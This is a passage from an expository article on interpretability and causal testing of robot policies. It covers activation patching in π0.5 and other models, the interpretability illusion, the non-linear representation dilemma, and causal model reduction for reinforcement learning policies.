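| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The omitted steps matter for some policies. They make up only 0.3% of steps for π0.5, but 60% for X-VLA. For GR00T N1.5, comparing the speed and direction of the hand instead of the actions lowers the rate from 57.0% to 6.7%. The result for π0.5 is by far the clearest. Random changes of the same size had no such effect, and halving the strength of the replacement made little difference.

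Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical arm. When they replaced its activations with those from the other task, the arm performed that task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the replacement, and did so once in 48 attempts with random changes. They also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 attempts, the arm reached for the object's old position, even when it closed its hand on empty space.

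This establishes that the replaced activations specify a movement to a particular place, but not that the policy normally replays movements. In π0.5, the replacement covered layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part that generates actions, which are the last two if the numbering starts at zero. By then, a policy that looks for the object afresh each time could already have worked out where to move. Its last layers would contain the coordinates, and reusing their activations would also send the arm to the old position.

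The physical arm also provides direct evidence against simple replay, because it went to the object's new position when nothing was replaced. At least for this policy and these distances, the arm uses visual input, and the replacement stops it from doing so. Researchers could test the rivals more fairly by inserting information about the goal at an early layer and leaving the later layers free to locate the object. A policy that uses the scene should then go to the object's current position, while one that has memorised a movement should go to the old one.

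The results of the experiments on instructions are also mixed. When the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. But with no instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where it doesn't. The policy evidently needs the text, although it may respond mainly to the names of objects and ignore words such as "not". An empty instruction is also unlike those the network was trained on, which could lower success for reasons unrelated to the goal.

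### When a patch takes a route of its own

Patching one direction in a layer avoids the problem of replacing everything in it, but the patch can change the behaviour as expected even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023.

A network with three units is enough to show how this happens. Unit A equals the load in kilograms, but no later layer uses it. Unit B is always zero, but later layers would respond to it strongly. Unit C also equals the load, and it is the one that normally matters. The signal that reaches the motors is

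$$y = 2B + C.$$

In a run at 2.2 kg, researchers patch the direction that combines A and B equally, using its value from a run at 2.0 kg. The two runs differ along this direction only because A differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, so A goes from 2.2 to 2.1 and B goes from 0 to −0.1. The signal becomes 2 × (−0.1) + 2.2 = 2.0, its value with the lighter load. The patch works perfectly even though, in normal runs, A has no effect and B never changes.

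The researchers can expose the illusion by patching each unit alone. Patching A does nothing because no later layer uses it, and patching B does nothing because it is zero in both runs. Patching C alone restores the signal. They could also hold C constant. The robot then stops responding to the load, although it would still respond if the direction through A and B carried the load signal.

The parts are harder to separate this way in a real layer with thousands of units. Researchers often find a direction by searching for the one whose patch has the largest effect, and that search can select a combination like A and B. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that sensible explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. A signal spread over many units will often have some part that later layers ignore, so an ignored part is not a sign of error. It matters more whether the part that later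 layers do use varies with the load in normal runs. In the example it does not, because B stays at zero.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Causal abstraction is a more general form of the patching test. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, such as "estimate the load, compare it with a limit, then choose a gait". They then look for a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's activations. If the mapping is right, swapping one of these parts between two runs should change the network's output just as swapping the corresponding variable would change the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

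Most studies allow only linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions in a layer. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks may store some things in other ways. For example, if a network stored the load as the size of an oscillation, no single direction would carry it at every moment. It therefore seems reasonable to allow more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that doing so without restriction makes the test worthless. Their argument has five premises:

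1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle list them. This is true of text, digital images and digital sensor readings.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost always holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random and one ignores rounding.
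3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm a place.
5. The network solves the task, so its normal outputs agree with the algorithm's.

For any algorithm that solves the task, there is a mapping under which every swap gives the predicted result. Roughly, the activations in a layer identify the input completely, so a flexible enough mapping can use them to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. It can then set the activations to make the network produce that output, even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

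The premises are idealised, and several are questionable for a robot's policy. A unit that outputs zero for all negative inputs discards information, so two different observations might produce identical activations. The proof also covers only algorithms without loops. But the practical results suggest that the problem doesn't depend on every premise being exactly true.

Sutter and colleagues tested flexible mappings on a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The mappings reached more than 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random. In another experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The mappings reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to trained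 models (31 million and 70 million weights) that had never learned the task.

One reply is that the mapping in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But their experiments measured accuracy on examples kept out of the mapping's training, so success on new examples of the same kind is not enough to show that the network uses the algorithm.

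Another reply is to keep the mappings simple. In the largest language model tested, an elaborate mapping worked at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. A linear mapping came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Simple mappings can therefore distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't, but they will miss whatever the network stores in a more complicated form. This trade-off, with no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow, is the dilemma in the paper's title.

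An explanation of a transition can predict a threshold, and testing that prediction partly guards against a flexible mapping that has only learned to produce the expected answer. Suppose such a mapping finds a "load estimate" in the small robot's network. The engineers can fit the same mapping to an untrained copy of the network, and should distrust the result if it works equally well there. They can also freeze the mapping, use it to cap the estimate at 1.2 kg, and check whether the collapse moves to 1.7 kg. They must not adjust the mapping using runs from this test, or the same problem could return.

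### Explaining behaviour without opening the network

Researchers can also test causes without looking at activations at all. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add small random shifts to a policy's actions and record how the total reward changes. They then compress the whole episode, with its hundreds of states and actions, into a model with two variables,

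$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}.$$

$Y$ is the total reward, $Z$ is a summary of the states and actions, and α is the strength of the effect. This is called causal model reduction. A learned function calculates $Z$ from the episode, and another converts the shifts in the actions into a single shift in $Z$.

The two functions have to be consistent, meaning that shifting the real actions and then summarising the episode should give the same distribution of results as summarising first and then shifting $Z$. Suppose, for example, that a task has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that don't affect each other, and that the summary is the reward, $Z = 3a_1 + a_2$. Shifting $a_1$ by 0.1 or $a_2$ by 0.3 then shifts $Z$ by 0.3.

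The functions may be nonlinear, so they could be flexible enough to fit anything. Kekić and colleagues prove that certain conditions limit this flexibility by allowing at most one exact solution, apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$. The noise must be additive and its distribution must meet a mathematical condition, $Z$ must have some effect on the reward, and the consistency must hold exactly for shifts of every size in all the states and actions. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact solution exists, and it doesn't fully extend to the experiments with trained policies, which shift only the actions and find approximate solutions.

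The reduction was still informative about two pendulum policies. It showed that one, which had learned to swing the pendulum upright, earned more reward when it swung clockwise from the right than anticlockwise from the left, although the physics is the same on both sides. For the other, it indicated that more negative torque near the end would raise the reward. That policy did tend to let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, and then had to swing it all the way round again.

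In a simulated game of table tennis, a robot arm did badly when it swung forward too early. It also had trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this account.

For the robot that collapses between 2.0 and 2.2 kg, randomly shifting the torque commands could distinguish two of the rival explanations. If the knee motors are at their limit, commanding more torque will change nothing, while commanding less will make falls more common. If the load estimate is too low, the motors still have torque to spare, and commanding more should help. This test requires no access to the network. It couldn't distinguish a saturated load estimate from a bifurcation in the network, though, because extra torque might help in both cases.

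The method may also work worst near a sharp transition. Kekić and colleagues assume that the reward rises in proportion to $Z$, with bell-shaped noise. Near the threshold, a robot either falls and earns almost no reward or crosses the floor and earns nearly the full reward, so the rewards form two separate groups. A graded measure, such as how far the body leans on each stride, would fit the model better and still vary among runs where the robot stays up.
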